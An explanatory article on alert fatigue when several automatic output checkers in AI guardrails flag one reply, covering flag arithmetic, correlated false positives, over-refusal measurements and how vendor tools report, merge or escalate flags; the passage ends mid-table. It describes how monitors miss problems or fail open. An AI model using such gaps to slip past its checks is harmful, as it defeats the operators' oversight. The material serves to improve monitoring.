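# Alert fatigue from multiple output checkers in AI guardrails, and how overlapping flags are merged or escalated

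## What is alert fatigue in a system with several output checkers?

Alert fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention and accuracy as alerts accumulate. The idea comes from hospitals, where monitors and prescribing software repeatedly interrupt staff, and from security operations centres, where analysts watch networks for intrusions. People who oversee AI systems now face it too, because many products built on language models run several automatic tests on each reply, and a person has to review some of the results. One faulty reply can set off several tests, so the reviewer sees the same fault several times.

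### Guardrails and checkers

The layer of software that holds these tests is usually called a guardrail. In Google Cloud's *Guardrails*, the term covers a collection of checks that restrict a model's inputs and outputs. Microsoft defines a guardrail as "a named collection of controls" and lists four points where the controls can act: the user's prompt, the request that an AI agent (a model that can operate other software) sends to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output.

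A checker is one automatic test of a model's output. Some checkers match patterns, such as the shape of a phone number. Others are classifiers, models trained to sort text into categories such as harassment or violence. A judge is a language model with written instructions to assess a text, and a groundedness check compares a reply with source documents. A checker can also combine methods. In Presidio, Microsoft's toolkit for finding personal data, a detector may use fixed rules, machine learning or both. *SafeGPT* (2026), a design for companies that use language models, has several checkers run in parallel on each output to detect bias, harmful content, breaches of company policy and, where trusted sources exist, factual errors.

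A flag is one checker's report that something in an output is wrong. An alert is one item in a human reviewer's queue, and it may stand for one flag or several. The underlying problem is the actual fault in the output.

### One reply, two problems, six flags

Suppose that a pharmacy's chat assistant sends a customer this reply:

"Jane Doe (555-0142) can take 8 g of paracetamol a day."

The reply has two problems: it discloses personal data and recommends a dangerous dose. Five checkers examine it and produce a total of six flags.

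| Flag | Checker | Span | Text inside the span | Underlying problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Personal-data detector | 0 to 8 | Jane Doe | Disclosure |
| B | Personal-data detector | 10 to 18 | 555-0142 | Disclosure |
| C | Privacy judge | 0 to 19 | Jane Doe (555-0142) | Disclosure |
| D | Medical-advice classifier | 0 to 54 | The whole reply | Dose |
| E | Check against source documents | 29 to 53 | 8 g of paracetamol a day | Dose |
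| F | Self-harm classifier | 29 to 47 | 8 g of paracetamol | Dose |

A span is the stretch of characters that a flag marks. Character positions start at 0 and include spaces and punctuation, and the end of a span is the position of the first character after it. The length is therefore the end minus the start, so a span for "Jane Doe" that runs from 0 to 8 has eight characters. A code example for Microsoft's Presidio uses the same convention, and the first "Bond" in "My name is Bond, James Bond" runs from 11 to 15.

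The flags are invented, but most resemble the output of real tools. The personal-data detector produces two flags because such detectors usually report each item separately. Amazon Web Services' reference page *GuardrailChecksSensitiveInformationResultEntry* describes one such detector, which gives each result a type such as NAME or PHONE, a start, an end and a confidence score. Flag E resembles the results described in Microsoft's *Text Groundedness Detection Operations*, which contain the unsupported text, its position and length, and a reason.

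Flag D covers all 54 characters because many classifiers score a text as a whole and give no positions. For example, OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to a free service that classifies harmful text and images, describes results that consist of a score for each category of harm. A system that needs a span for such a result has little choice but to mark the entire reply, including the name and phone number, which are unrelated to the dose.

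Flag F assumes a self-harm classifier that marks particular words. OpenAI's categories include instructions or advice on self-harm, and a very large dose of a common painkiller looks much like such advice. The label is doubtful because the assistant made a medical error and nobody mentioned self-harm. But a reviewer who opens F still finds a real error, so F is not a false alarm.

### From the score to the reviewer's queue

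Flag B starts as a score, say 0.8, that the personal-data detector gives to a string shaped like a phone number at positions 10 to 18. The application around the detector determines what happens next. In June 2026, AWS introduced a set of checks that explicitly separates detection from the decision about what to do. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) covers filters for harmful content, prompt attacks and sensitive information. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* explains that these checks return scores between 0 and 1 and do not block or alter anything.

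The application then compares the score with a threshold, the lowest score that it treats as a flag. AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores* includes a sample result in which one text scores 0.8 for violence and 0.2 for hate. That text draws one flag at a threshold of 0.5 and two at 0.1. AWS leaves the choice of threshold to the customer. Presidio has a default threshold, which Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer API Reference* describes as a minimum confidence value. OpenAI supplies a yes or no result alongside its scores. It warns that customers' own rules based on the scores may need recalibration, because it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model. The number of flags can therefore change even if the customer changes no settings.

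With a threshold of 0.5, the phone number's score of 0.8 is high enough to raise a flag. The application can block the reply, ask the model for another, mask the number or route the case to a person. Escalation means sending an alert to a person, or to someone more senior or faster to respond. Many flags are never escalated. In the *SafeGPT* design, the system first tries to rephrase or regenerate a faulty reply, and a human sees the case only if that fails.

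If the application forwards B, the reviewer gets an alert about a phone number at characters 10 to 18. If it forwards every flag this way, the reviewer gets six alerts. According to AWS's *Concepts*, the AWS checks return their findings grouped by check, which makes it easy to trace a finding to its origin. That grouping would put A and B together but leave C, which comes from a different checker, elsewhere in the queue, though all three concern one disclosure.

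### Severity and confidence

A reviewer with a long queue wants to see the worst cases first, and finding them depends on each flag's severity and confidence. Severity is how bad the problem would be if the flag is right, and confidence is how likely the flag is to be right. A flag can be high on one and low on the other. A detector may be almost certain about a phone number whose disclosure does little harm, while a self-harm classifier may be unsure about a sentence that could lead to someone's death.

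Vendors do not use "severity" and "confidence" consistently. In Microsoft's *Harm categories*, severity refers to the consequences of showing the content, on a scale from 0 to 7 for text. OpenAI's scores, from 0 to 1, represent the model's confidence that a category applies. The AWS content filter returns a field named "severityScore", but AWS describes a higher value as a stronger match to the category, which is closer to confidence. Anyone who sorts a mixed queue by "score" is therefore comparing different quantities. Content that the AWS filter scores at 0.8 is not necessarily more harmful than text with a score of 0.6.

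### How often a checker is right

Three rates describe a checker's performance. Recall is the share of real problems that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that concern a real problem, and reviewers notice this rate most directly.

Suppose an assistant sends 1,000 replies, 20 of which contain a dangerous dose. A checker flags 18 of the 20, so its recall is 90%. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless replies, a false positive rate of 5%. The reviewer receives 67 alerts, and only 18 of them are correct, so precision is about 27%. Nearly three in four alerts are false, despite the low false positive rate, because dangerous replies are rare. A higher threshold would remove some of the 49 false flags, but it would probably also lose some of the 18 true ones.

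A detector's score also depends on the unit counted. Microsoft defines precision and recall for Presidio per item of personal data, so flags A and B would count as two successes, though they would count as one if the unit were the reply. A detector can therefore score well on a per-item measure while filling the queue with separate alerts about a single disclosure.

### What fatigue means

Alert fatigue has no settled definition. A scoping review, *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, tried to harmonise existing definitions but had difficulty because many publications described the condition only loosely or not at all. The recurring themes were an excessive number of alarms and a weaker response to them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of hospital alerting, treats the condition as a change in both behaviour and thinking.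 Staff override more alerts, meaning they dismiss them without following them, and they shift from deliberate assessment to quick rules of thumb.

Override rates alone are a poor measure of alert fatigue. A reviewer who dismisses nine in ten alerts may be exhausted, or nine in ten alerts may be false. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, acknowledge that overrides are frequently justified. The definition of alert fatigue should therefore include accuracy. Fatigue has set in when reviewers start to misjudge cases they would have judged correctly with fewer alerts.

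Ancker and colleagues also distinguish two explanations for alert fatigue. In cognitive overload, people receive more information than they have the time or mental resources to sort, and uninformative alerts make this worse. In desensitisation, people respond less to an alert because they have seen it many times before. The remedy for overload is fewer uninformative alerts or simpler work, while the remedy for desensitisation is to retire old alerts or change how they look. The team's primary care records gave more support to overload, since clinicians accepted fewer alerts as the number of alerts and the share of repeats rose, but their response to newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months.

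AI oversight is heading for similar conditions. The EU's AI Act calls for people to oversee high-risk systems effectively, and Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, point out that someone still has to review whatever an automated monitor flags. They compare these reviewers to security analysts, who already face thousands of alerts a day, and add that the work often takes specialist knowledge. In the pharmacy case, a reviewer who does not know how much paracetamol is safe cannot settle flags D, E and F, however carefully they read them.

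Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that most of the burden now falls on users, who have almost no means to carry it. Their position paper does not measure fatigue among guardrail reviewers, but it explains why adding a human reviewer does not guarantee that the person can review well.

### False alarms and repeats

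A reviewer's queue can contain false alarms, which are alerts with no underlying problem, and repeats, which are alerts about a problem already in the queue.

The six pharmacy flags, sent on as six alerts, have a precision of 100% because each one points to a real fault. But there are only two faults, so four of the alerts are repeats, and a manager who tracked only precision would not notice them.

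Writers on alert fatigue often don't distinguish repeated alerts from false ones. In *What is alert fatigue?*, an introductory IBM page, Krantz and Jonker describe security teams that investigate several alerts about one event without realising that the alerts are linked, which they count as one way false positives multiply. Ancker and colleagues could not check more than a million alerts by hand, so they used the share of repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts. They defined a repeat as an alert to the same clinician about the same patient within the same year and, based on earlier research, regarded such alerts as often equivalent to false alarms.

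That makes sense for a doctor who already knows about a patient's allergy. It fits output checkers less well, because a second flag may come from a different test and add new information. Flag D only marks the reply as containing questionable medical advice. Flag E can add the reason, which is that the pharmacy's own documents do not support the dose. A reviewer doesn't need a second alert about the dose, but may well want the information in it.

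False alarms and repeated flags also need different treatment. An operator can reduce false alarms by raising a threshold or improving a checker. These steps help little with repeats like the six pharmacy flags, which are all correct and could all have high scores. Merging handles repeats by combining several flags about one underlying problem into a single alert, but it doesn't correct false flags.

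The same reply can create both burdens. OpenAI notes that a refusal can set off a flag if it discusses harmful content. Suppose the customer had asked about taking 8 g of paracetamol and the assistant had correctly answered that this dose is dangerous. The medical-advice classifier and the self-harm classifier might both flag that answer. Merging their flags would save the reviewer one alert, but the remaining alert would still be a false alarm.

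## Why do several checkers raise several alerts about one problem?

Operators run several checkers because no single one covers every kind of harm. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared general language models and dedicated safety classifiers on the same test items. ShieldGemma, a Google classifier whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50% of the harmful items, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 missed about 35%. An operator who relied on either would want a second checker to catch what it missed. But the second checker usually covers some of the same harms as the first, so a problem that both cover gets flagged twice.

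### Overlapping categories

Bhavsar's *Production Guardrails for AI* lists several pairs of output checks with overlapping definitions. The toxicity check detects harmful or offensive text and the sexism check detects discriminatory language, so a sexist insult fits both. "Context adherence" tests whether the source documents support a claim, while "correctness" tests for factual errors with or without documents. The pharmacy assistant's claim about paracetamol would probably fail both checks.

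Removing one check from such a pair would let some errors through. If a source document contains an error and the assistant repeats it faithfully, the reply passes the context adherence check, and only the correctness check can catch the mistake. An operator who wants to catch both kinds of error therefore has to expect two flags whenever a reply contains both.

### Words that set off several checkers

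Checkers with different categories can also react to the same words. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Reconstructed* that the usual way of training safety classifiers encourages this. The training rewards only the final verdict, safe or unsafe, so a model can do well by relying on a few telltale words alone.

The team tested this with harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of them, the largest version of Qwen3Guard 20%, and the larger of two Granite Guardian models 27%, although the three checkers come from different developers. In a separate test, all three families wrongly flagged harmless prompts more often as the number of suspicious phrases in them grew. The team's own checker, LLaDA-Guard, wrongly flagged 12% of the prompts in the first test and none in the second. Both tests used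 prompts, but a checker that reacts to "kill" in a question will probably react to it in an answer too.

Checkers with similar weaknesses do not always flag the same text. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a study by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared the filters of three cloud platforms. Each platform wrongly blocked at least one harmless code review request, but the first platform blocked only one, which the other two allowed.

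A shared mistake also doesn't prove a shared weakness. In one of Hu's examples, a person describes coming out to their parents, and two of three language models flag the sentence as unsafe. Those two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, flagged 85% and 40% of all harmless items in the study. Two unrelated checkers with those rates would both flag about 34% of harmless texts by chance.

### Reactions to the user's prompt

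Many checkers read the user's prompt along with the reply, because a reply such as "Yes, that's fine" means little without the question. The prompt can then affect how they judge the reply. For example, if a customer asks the pharmacy assistant how many tablets would kill a person, the question alone might lead several checkers to flag a reply that only urges the customer to call the emergency services.

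Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, using Llama Guard 3 on prompts and replies in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. When a harmful prompt was paired with a harmless reply, the checker labelled both harmful in 4% of pairs if it could see the prompt while checking the reply, and in 1% if it could not.

However, hiding the prompt also made Llama Guard miss more harmful replies. Among pairs in which both the prompt and the reply were harmful, the share in which it flagged the prompt but passed the reply rose from 16% to 26%. An operator who hides the prompt to avoid false flags will therefore miss more real problems.

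Lek and colleagues found that the prompt changed the verdict on the reply in about 30% of cases for WildGuard and several other checkers, compared with 6% for LLaDA-Guard. Checkers that use separate templates for prompts and replies largely avoid this problem.

### Separate checkers need not be independent

Checkers that run on separate machines and exchange no information may still produce statistically dependent flags. Two checkers are independent if a flag from one doesn't change the chance of a flag from the other. Checkers that share categories, trigger words or prompts are not independent.

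*Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a test in which Llama Guard and a judge based on a DeepSeek model assessed the same 400 replies to harmful requests. Llama Guard labelled 62 replies unsafe. The DeepSeek judge labelled 49 unsafe, including 36 of the 62. If the two were independent, they would have agreed on about eight unsafe replies (62 × 49 ÷ 400).

Much of this agreement may be legitimate, because two good checkers should both flag a harmful reply. Testing whether their false alarms are independent requires looking only at harmless replies, and those can't be identified among the 400 without a trusted verdict on each one.

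### The arithmetic of flags and alerts

If k checkers each have a false positive rate of f, together they raise an average of kf flags per harmless reply. The averages add whether or not the checkers' errors are correlated. For example, five checkers with a 2% rate raise an average of 0.1 flags per harmless reply, or one flag for every ten harmless replies.

The chance that a harmless reply draws at least one flag depends on how often the checkers make mistakes on the same replies. If k checkers make mistakes independently, each with a false positive rate of f, the chance is 1 − (1 − f)^k, or 9.6% for five checkers at 2%. It would be 2% if all five always made their mistakes on the same replies, and 10% if no two ever did. When false positives are rare, independence is therefore close to the worst case for the reviewer's queue.

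Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for the cases in between. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of two events and ρ their correlation, which is 0 for independent events and 1 for events that always occur together. The probability of both is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

They apply it to two safeguards that both fail on the same input, but it holds for any two yes-or-no events, including two false flags on one reply. For two checkers with a false positive rate of 2%, 1,000 harmless replies give these averages:

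| Correlation | Flags | Replies with two flags | Replies with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.4 | 39.6 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 10.2 | 29.8 |
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The last column is the number of alerts that remain if the system sends one per reply. At a correlation of 0, merging removes almost nothing. For Llama Guard and the DeepSeek judge, the correlation is about 0.6, although this includes their agreement on real harm. Sending one alert per reply would have reduced their 111 flags to 75 alerts.

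The formula covers only two checkers. With five, the correlations between pairs are not enough to determine how many replies get at least one flag, because three or more checkers can flag the same reply. An operator can instead run all five on the same sample of harmless replies and count how many get flagged at least once.

### Do five guards block 41% of legitimate traffic?

A common warning about false alarms uses the same arithmetic. Bhavsar writes in *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide from the software company Splunk, that five chained guards, each 90% accurate, block 41% of legitimate traffic. The figure is 1 − 0.9⁵, where 0.9⁵ is about 0.59. *LLM Guardrails in Production* (tianpan.co, 2025) presents the 59% as the correctness of the whole system.

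Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, on harmful and harmless items together, so 90% accuracy doesn't imply a false positive rate of 10%, as the calculation assumes. If half the test items are harmful, a checker can reach 90% accuracy with 80% recall and no false positives, or with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 20%. Five independent checkers with no false positives would block no legitimate traffic, while five with a 20% false positive rate would block 67% of it.

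Hu's measurements include a real example of this. On test sets in which about half the items were harmful, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and Google's Gemma-2-9B had similar accuracy, 84.7% and 82.7%, but their false positive rates were 5.7% and 27.2%. Five independent checkers would together flag 25% of harmless items at the lower rate and 80% at the higher rate. The method behind the 41% claim would have predicted 56% and 61% from their accuracy. That method can also mislead when checkers err mostly by missing harm, and *GuardSet-X* (2025), a test of safety classifiers, found that they often do.

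The claim also assumes that the guards' false positives are independent. Even if each guard did have a false positive rate of 10%, the five together could block anywhere from 10% of legitimate traffic, if their false positives overlapped completely, to 50%, if they didn't overlap at all.

Measured false-alarm rates for output filters can be far lower. Unit 42 sent 1,000 harmless prompts through the three cloud platforms with every content-safety filter at its strictest setting. No platform's output filters blocked more than two replies. The input filters blocked 1, 6 and 131 prompts. Each count covers a platform's filters as a group, so it already reflects any overlap between them. The study predates March 2025. It left out checks for factual grounding, so a system with them could have more false alarms.

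The warning is still a useful reminder that small rates add up. Bhavsar recommends a combined false positive rate below 2%. To stay under that limit, five independent checkers would each need a rate of about 0.4%.

### What merging does to 10,000 replies

Suppose an assistant sends 10,000 replies, and 100 of them contain one real problem each. Five checkers examine every reply, each with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%. On average, the checkers raise 400 true flags on the faulty replies (100 × 5 × 0.8) and 990 false flags on the 9,900 harmless ones (9,900 × 5 × 0.02).

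The simplest way to merge flags is to send one alert per reply, however many flags it has. The result depends on how much the checkers' false positives overlap. The table assumes the checkers miss faulty replies independently of each other.

| Method | True alerts | False alerts | Total | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alert per flag | 400 | 990 | 1,390 | 29% |
| One alert per reply, independent false positives | 100 | 951 | 1,051 | 9.5% |
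| One alert per reply, fully overlapping false positives | 100 | 198 | 298 | 34% |

If false positives are independent, merging cuts the queue by 24%. Nearly all of the reduction comes from true flags, because a faulty reply gets four flags on average and merging removes three of them. About 913 of the 951 harmless replies in the queue have only one flag, so merging doesn't reduce their number of alerts.

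After the merge, precision falls from 29% to 9.5%, but it was higher before only because each problem counted about four times. The reviewer sees slightly fewer false alerts and still finds practically all of the 100 problems. The number of items a reviewer has to open per real problem is a more informative measure, and it falls from about 14 to 10.5.

If the false positives coincide fully, merging removes 79% of the items. The reviewer then opens about three per real problem.

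Real systems are likely to fall in between, partly because some subjects are hard for every checker. Suppose 5% of the harmless replies deal with a sensitive subject on which each checker has a false positive rate of 21%, and the rate is 1% on everything else. The average is still 2%, so the checkers produce the same 990 false flags. Even if the checkers are independent within each group, the number of harmless replies with at least one flag falls from 951 to about 804. The total saving from merging rises from 24% to 35%.

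False positive rates do vary this much with the material. Alotaibi and Ahmed used general instructions to set the threshold for one of the safeguards they tested. It blocked 1.8% of those instructions, but 26% of a set of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. An operator who takes f from a vendor's test may therefore badly misjudge the number of alerts.

Although overlap is welcome on harmless replies, it lets more faulty ones through. If all five checkers caught the same 80 of 100 problems, the other 20 would never reach a reviewer, whereas five independent checkers with the same catch rate would together miss almost none. Correlated errors also make agreement between checkers weaker evidence of a real problem, which matters for any rule that combines their scores.

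Merging therefore removes repeats but leaves most independent false alarms. These figures are counts of items, and the time a reviewer spends may not fall in proportion.

### Separate tests and the assembled system

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested whether measurements of individual safeguards predict how a whole system behaves. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open chat model, and sent it 100 harmless prompts that matched a set of harmful ones. They counted a false refusal whenever a prompt got no answer, whether a safeguard blocked it or the model declined.

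Five of the safeguards only inspect text or the model's internal signals. The other two change how the model answers. One adds instructions that make the model more likely to refuse, and the other sends the model several slightly altered copies of the prompt and returns an answer that reflects the majority of the responses.

Tested one at a time, the safeguards falsely refused between 8% and 39% of the prompts. Across these tests, 60% of the prompts were refused at least once. That figure would have been 81% if the safeguards had refused prompts independently and 39% if their refusals had overlapped completely, so they tended to refuse the same prompts. Part of the overlap came from the chat model, which refused 8% of the prompts with no safeguard active. If those eight prompts are in every safeguard's count, independent refusals on the other 92 would give a total of about 68%, and the safeguards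 themselves account for less of the overlap than a comparison with 81% would imply.

The assembled system refused 83% of the prompts, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the excess to the two safeguards that change how the model answers, because the other safeguards then work with an altered generation. The pattern was similar on 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal, where the refusal rate predicted from the separate tests was 90% and the measured rate was 99.5%. They could not confirm the effect with a second, more cautious chat model, because its predicted and measured rates were both 100%.

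Output checkers that only read the same finished reply do not affect one another in this way, so an operator can run them separately on the same replies and combine the results to get the right number of alerts. This fails when a flag leads to a new text, as in the *SafeGPT* design, because the next checks run on the new text. To measure how many false alerts such a system sends, an operator has to run the whole system on harmless prompts.

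## What do current guardrail tools do when several checkers fire?

Few current tools merge overlapping flags. Most either report one flag and drop the rest, or pass on every flag and leave the operator to sort them. Current tools use four designs: they stop at the first checker that blocks, report every flag, reduce all flags to one verdict, or use one combined checker instead of several. Some tools support more than one design, and a single setting can determine what the reviewer sees.

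### Stopping at the first block

Stopping early saves time and computing costs, because once a checker has blocked a reply, the customer won't see it whatever later checks find. Guardrails AI, which publishes an open-source library of output checks, says the library exits early to spend as little time as possible on an output that is going to fail.

Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* describes a gateway, in beta as of May 2026, that runs up to three blocking checkers on a reply at the same time. The gateway blocks the reply as soon as one of them flags it, and the error message names that checker. An operator can also add one checker that rewrites text, for example to mask personal data, but it runs only if the reply passes all the blocking checkers.

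Suppose the pharmacy from the earlier example uses the ready-made checkers for personal data, invented facts and unsafe content (including self-harm). All three could flag the reply about Jane Doe. If the checker for invented facts finishes first, the error names only that checker. A reviewer who relies on the error may check the dose and never learn that the assistant also disclosed a phone number.

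Each checker returns a confidence value, but the gateway blocks on any flag regardless of confidence, so a doubtful self-harm flag from a faster checker can hide a near-certain flag for the phone number. The same reply might also appear as a privacy problem one day and a factual error the next, depending on which checker flags it first. Counts of blocks by checker therefore partly measure which checker is fastest.

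Databricks' logs can restore some of the missing detail. If the operator turns on logging for both the gateway and the model behind the checkers, the logs contain the raw reply and one row for each checker call, linked by a shared request number. Databricks also offers a log mode, in which a checker records its result but blocks nothing. An operator could run all the checkers in this mode for a while to measure how often they flag the same replies.

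NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit, calls its checkers "rails". According to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.guardrails.rails_manager*, one of the toolkit's two engines runs the rails in sequence by default and stops at the first failure. If the operator runs them in parallel, the first unsafe result cancels the others. A cancelled rail has no verdict, so a reviewer who wants one must rerun the check.

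NVIDIA's *Checking Messages Against Rails* describes a result that contains a status, the final text and, if a rail blocked the reply, that rail's name. If rails only changed the text, the result doesn't name any of them, because several may have contributed. For example, if one rail masked Jane Doe's name and another masked her number, the application would receive the masked reply and the status "MODIFIED", but no record of which rail made which change.

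Some tools run checkers in a fixed order and change the text along the way, which can prevent repeated flags. Cloudera's *Comprehensive Guardrail run sequence* puts the personal-data step before the judge that reads the finished reply. If that step masks the name and number, the judge is unlikely to report a disclosure (flag C). But masking also shifts the rest of the text. Replacing the originals with "[NAME]" and "[PHONE]" moves the start of the dose from character 29 to character 26, so software that compares later flags with earlier ones has to correct for the shift.

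### Reporting every flag

A tool that reports every flag loses less information, but someone has to work out which flags belong together. Amazon Bedrock, AWS's platform for AI models, has two interfaces that report every flag. AWS's *InvokeGuardrailChecks* specifies the output of one of them, a set of detect-only checks from June 2026. For the pharmacy reply, the personal-data check would return flags A and B with their positions. The content filter covers hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct, but has no category for a wrong dose. The pharmacy would need other checkers for flags D, E and F, and would itself have to combine their output with the AWS results.

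The other interface, which AWS describes in its *ApplyGuardrail* documentation, returns one overall action and separate findings for each policy. The application can read only the action, while a reviewer can go through the findings. *ApplyGuardrail* can also compare a reply with source documents. For the pharmacy reply, the findings could include the name, the phone number and a low score for agreement with the documents.

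These findings include less location information than those of the detect-only checks. Personal-data entries include the matching text but not its position, so a program that needs a span has to search for the text, and will find two possible spans if a name occurs twice. The finding on source documents includes a score and a threshold but no excerpt, so the reviewer has to search for the unsupported claim.

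One setting in OpenAI's guardrails library switches between designs. By default, a checker that finds a violation raises an exception, an error that interrupts the program. According to OpenAI's documentation, the exception carries only that checker's result. If the operator suppresses the exception, the program receives a list of all results. An operator who wants reviewers to see both the disclosure and the dose therefore has to suppress the exception and write the code that blocks the reply.

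NVIDIA's *Running Checks with Guardrails* describes another, more detailed interface, which returns an overall status and a status for each rail. In its sample, a user asks how to collect a life insurance policy and the assistant answers, "You are stupid." The overall status is "blocked", but the individual statuses show that the check on the harmless question blocked it and the check on the insult passed. A reviewer who saw only the overall status would probably conclude that the output check had worked.

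A checker's absence from the results doesn't always mean it found nothing. The blocked samples in Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* list only the rail that blocked. A checker may also have failed to run. By default, OpenAI treats a checker that fails to run as having found no violation, whereas Databricks blocks the reply and names the failed checker. OpenAI's results have a separate field for failed runs, which an operator should include in the alert. Otherwise, the reviewer may assume that a dose check found no violation when it actually failed to run.

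Comparing results from different checkers also requires a common format. NVIDIA used to let developers choose whether "true" meant safe or unsafe. Its *Rail Outcomes* replaces this with three explicit decisions (allow, block and transform), each of which can carry a reason and details such as categories and scores. The scores can still run in opposite directions. One of NVIDIA's examples blocks text that scores below 0.7 for safety, while a high score in AWS's content filter indicates a problem. Software that ranked both kinds of score in one list without converting them would place some of the safest replies among the worst.

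### Reducing all flags to one verdict

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presented an open-source guardrail system for AI agents. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture* describes the system as a policy engine that coordinates several checkers, which it calls scanners. Their coverage overlaps. For example, Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* assigns both a trained classifier and a pattern-matching scanner to prompts that tell a model to ignore its instructions.

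Each LlamaFirewall scan returns one decision, one reason and one score. Meta lists three possible decisions: allow, block and "human in the loop required". The third explicitly calls for escalation, so the application doesn't have to infer that from the score. In a sample from Meta's *How to use LlamaFirewall*, a malicious prompt gets the decision "block", the reason "prompt_guard" and a score of 0.95.

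The guide's examples use one scanner at a time, and it gives no rule for scanners that disagree, so an operator should test inputs that set off two scanners, including a case where one returns a block and the other a request for human review. The format is also limited to a single score, which for the pharmacy reply can't represent both near certainty about a phone number and doubt about self-harm.

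The R package llmshieldr documents its route from flags to verdict in more detail. It calls a flag a "finding", and llmshieldr includes this sample record for an email address in a prompt:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| rule_id | llm02.pii.email | The rule that matched |
| owasp | llm02 | The risk category, from a list by the security organisation OWASP |
| severity | medium | One of four levels, from low to critical |
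| action | redact | What the rule calls for |
| description | Email address. | An explanation for people |
| source | rules | The kind of check that produced the finding |

The record stores severity and action separately, so a rule can require redaction at any severity. It has no field for confidence. The sample also omits the span, which is optional in llmshieldr, so a reviewer would have to search for the email address.

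llmshieldr's *Architecture* gives the order of decisions. A reply is blocked if any finding is critical, if any finding calls for a block, or if the combined risk score exceeds a limit. Otherwise, a finding that calls for redaction, or a moderately high score, leads to redaction. If the two personal-data flags called for redaction and the medical-advice flag for a block, the pharmacy reply would be blocked. The report contains a list of findings beside the verdict, so a reviewer can still see that there was more than one problem.

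llmshieldr can escalate to a person, but only if the operator's policy turns a block into an escalation. A reply that it merely redacts doesn't reach a reviewer by this route. Had the assistant disclosed the phone number without the dangerous dose, the package might have masked the number and sent the reply on.

In Guardrails AI's library, the outcome depends on the action the operator assigned to each checker, or "validator". An exception takes effect immediately. Otherwise, the library gives priority to withholding the text, then to asking the model for a new answer, and last to correcting the text automatically.

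This order can delay a correction. Suppose the personal-data validator, which masks text, and the check against source documents, which asks for a new answer, both flag the pharmacy reply. The request for a new answer takes priority, so the library sends information about the dose to the model. The second answer may contain the phone number again, and the validator can then mask it in the next round. The customer is protected if the rounds don't run out, but a reviewer who sees only the final text would not know that the first answer had two faults.

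### Using one combined checker

An operator can also avoid repeated flags by asking one model to look for every kind of problem. The team behind GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for questions about public services, chose this approach in July 2024. Testers trying to provoke bad answers had found problems that the team didn't expect to fix by changing the assistant's instructions. The decision record, *Output guardrails* (2024), compares a separate model call for each check with a single call that combines all the instructions. It also considers a fine-tuned model, which has extra training for the task.

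Separate calls were more transparent and flexible than a single call, but they took longer, cost more because they used more tokens (the units of text that determine the price), and were more likely to hit the provider's usage limits. The single call needed long instructions, which created a risk of failure. The team, which had a deadline for a live pilot, chose a single call to GPT-4o after each answer. It reported good accuracy in testing, but the record contains no figures.

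The team also considered naming the failed checks in the message to the user, but chose a single response saying that the answer had triggered a guardrail. With the same design, the pharmacy's reviewer would get one alert instead of six, but the alert wouldn't distinguish the disclosure from the dose. The record lists the order and relative importance of the checks as later work, along with the false positive rate, which the team feared would make the service less useful. The team accepted some missed problems because the pilot was closed to the public.

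Databricks recommends limiting each custom checker to a single concern ("One prompt, one concern") so that operators can adjust, audit or turn off each one separately. If one prompt covered several concerns, a change to its instructions about medical doses could also affect how the model judges personal data, and the operator would have to test both again.

The loss of detail comes partly from the output format. Databricks' ready-made checker for unsafe content covers hate speech, violence, self-harm and other harms, but returns only a yes or no and a confidence value. AWS's content filter is also a single check, but it returns a score for each category. A combined checker that listed every problem with the relevant words would give the reviewer most of what separate checkers provide.

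A combined checker gives only one opinion, even if its output is better. No other checker can catch the dose if it overlooks it, or cast doubt on its flag if the reply is harmless. Separate checkers can have the same weakness if they all use the same model, even with different instructions. Databricks lets operators choose the model behind each checker, so an operator who wants independent opinions can choose different models.

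A combined checker is also a single point of failure, although separate checkers create more opportunities for something to break. Suppose each checker fails to run on 1% of 10,000 replies, independently of the others:

| Design | Replies with no check at all | Replies missing at least one check |
|---|---|---|
| One combined checker | 100 | 100 |
| Five separate checkers | Practically none | About 490 |

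If the system lets a reply through when a checker fails, as OpenAI's library does by default, a single combined checker sends out 100 replies without any check, while five separate checkers would leave about 490 replies partly checked. If the system blocks on failure, as Databricks' does, the combined checker blocks 100 replies for technical reasons and the separate checkers block about 490. Separate checkers therefore protect better against harm when the system lets replies through on failure, but can block more replies needlessly when it doesn't.

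### Which tools merge overlapping flags?

Only two of these tools document a form of merging, and neither is designed to group alerts for a reviewer.

| Tool | What it returns when two checkers flag one reply | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| Databricks' gateway | An error with the name of the first checker to flag | Left to the operator |
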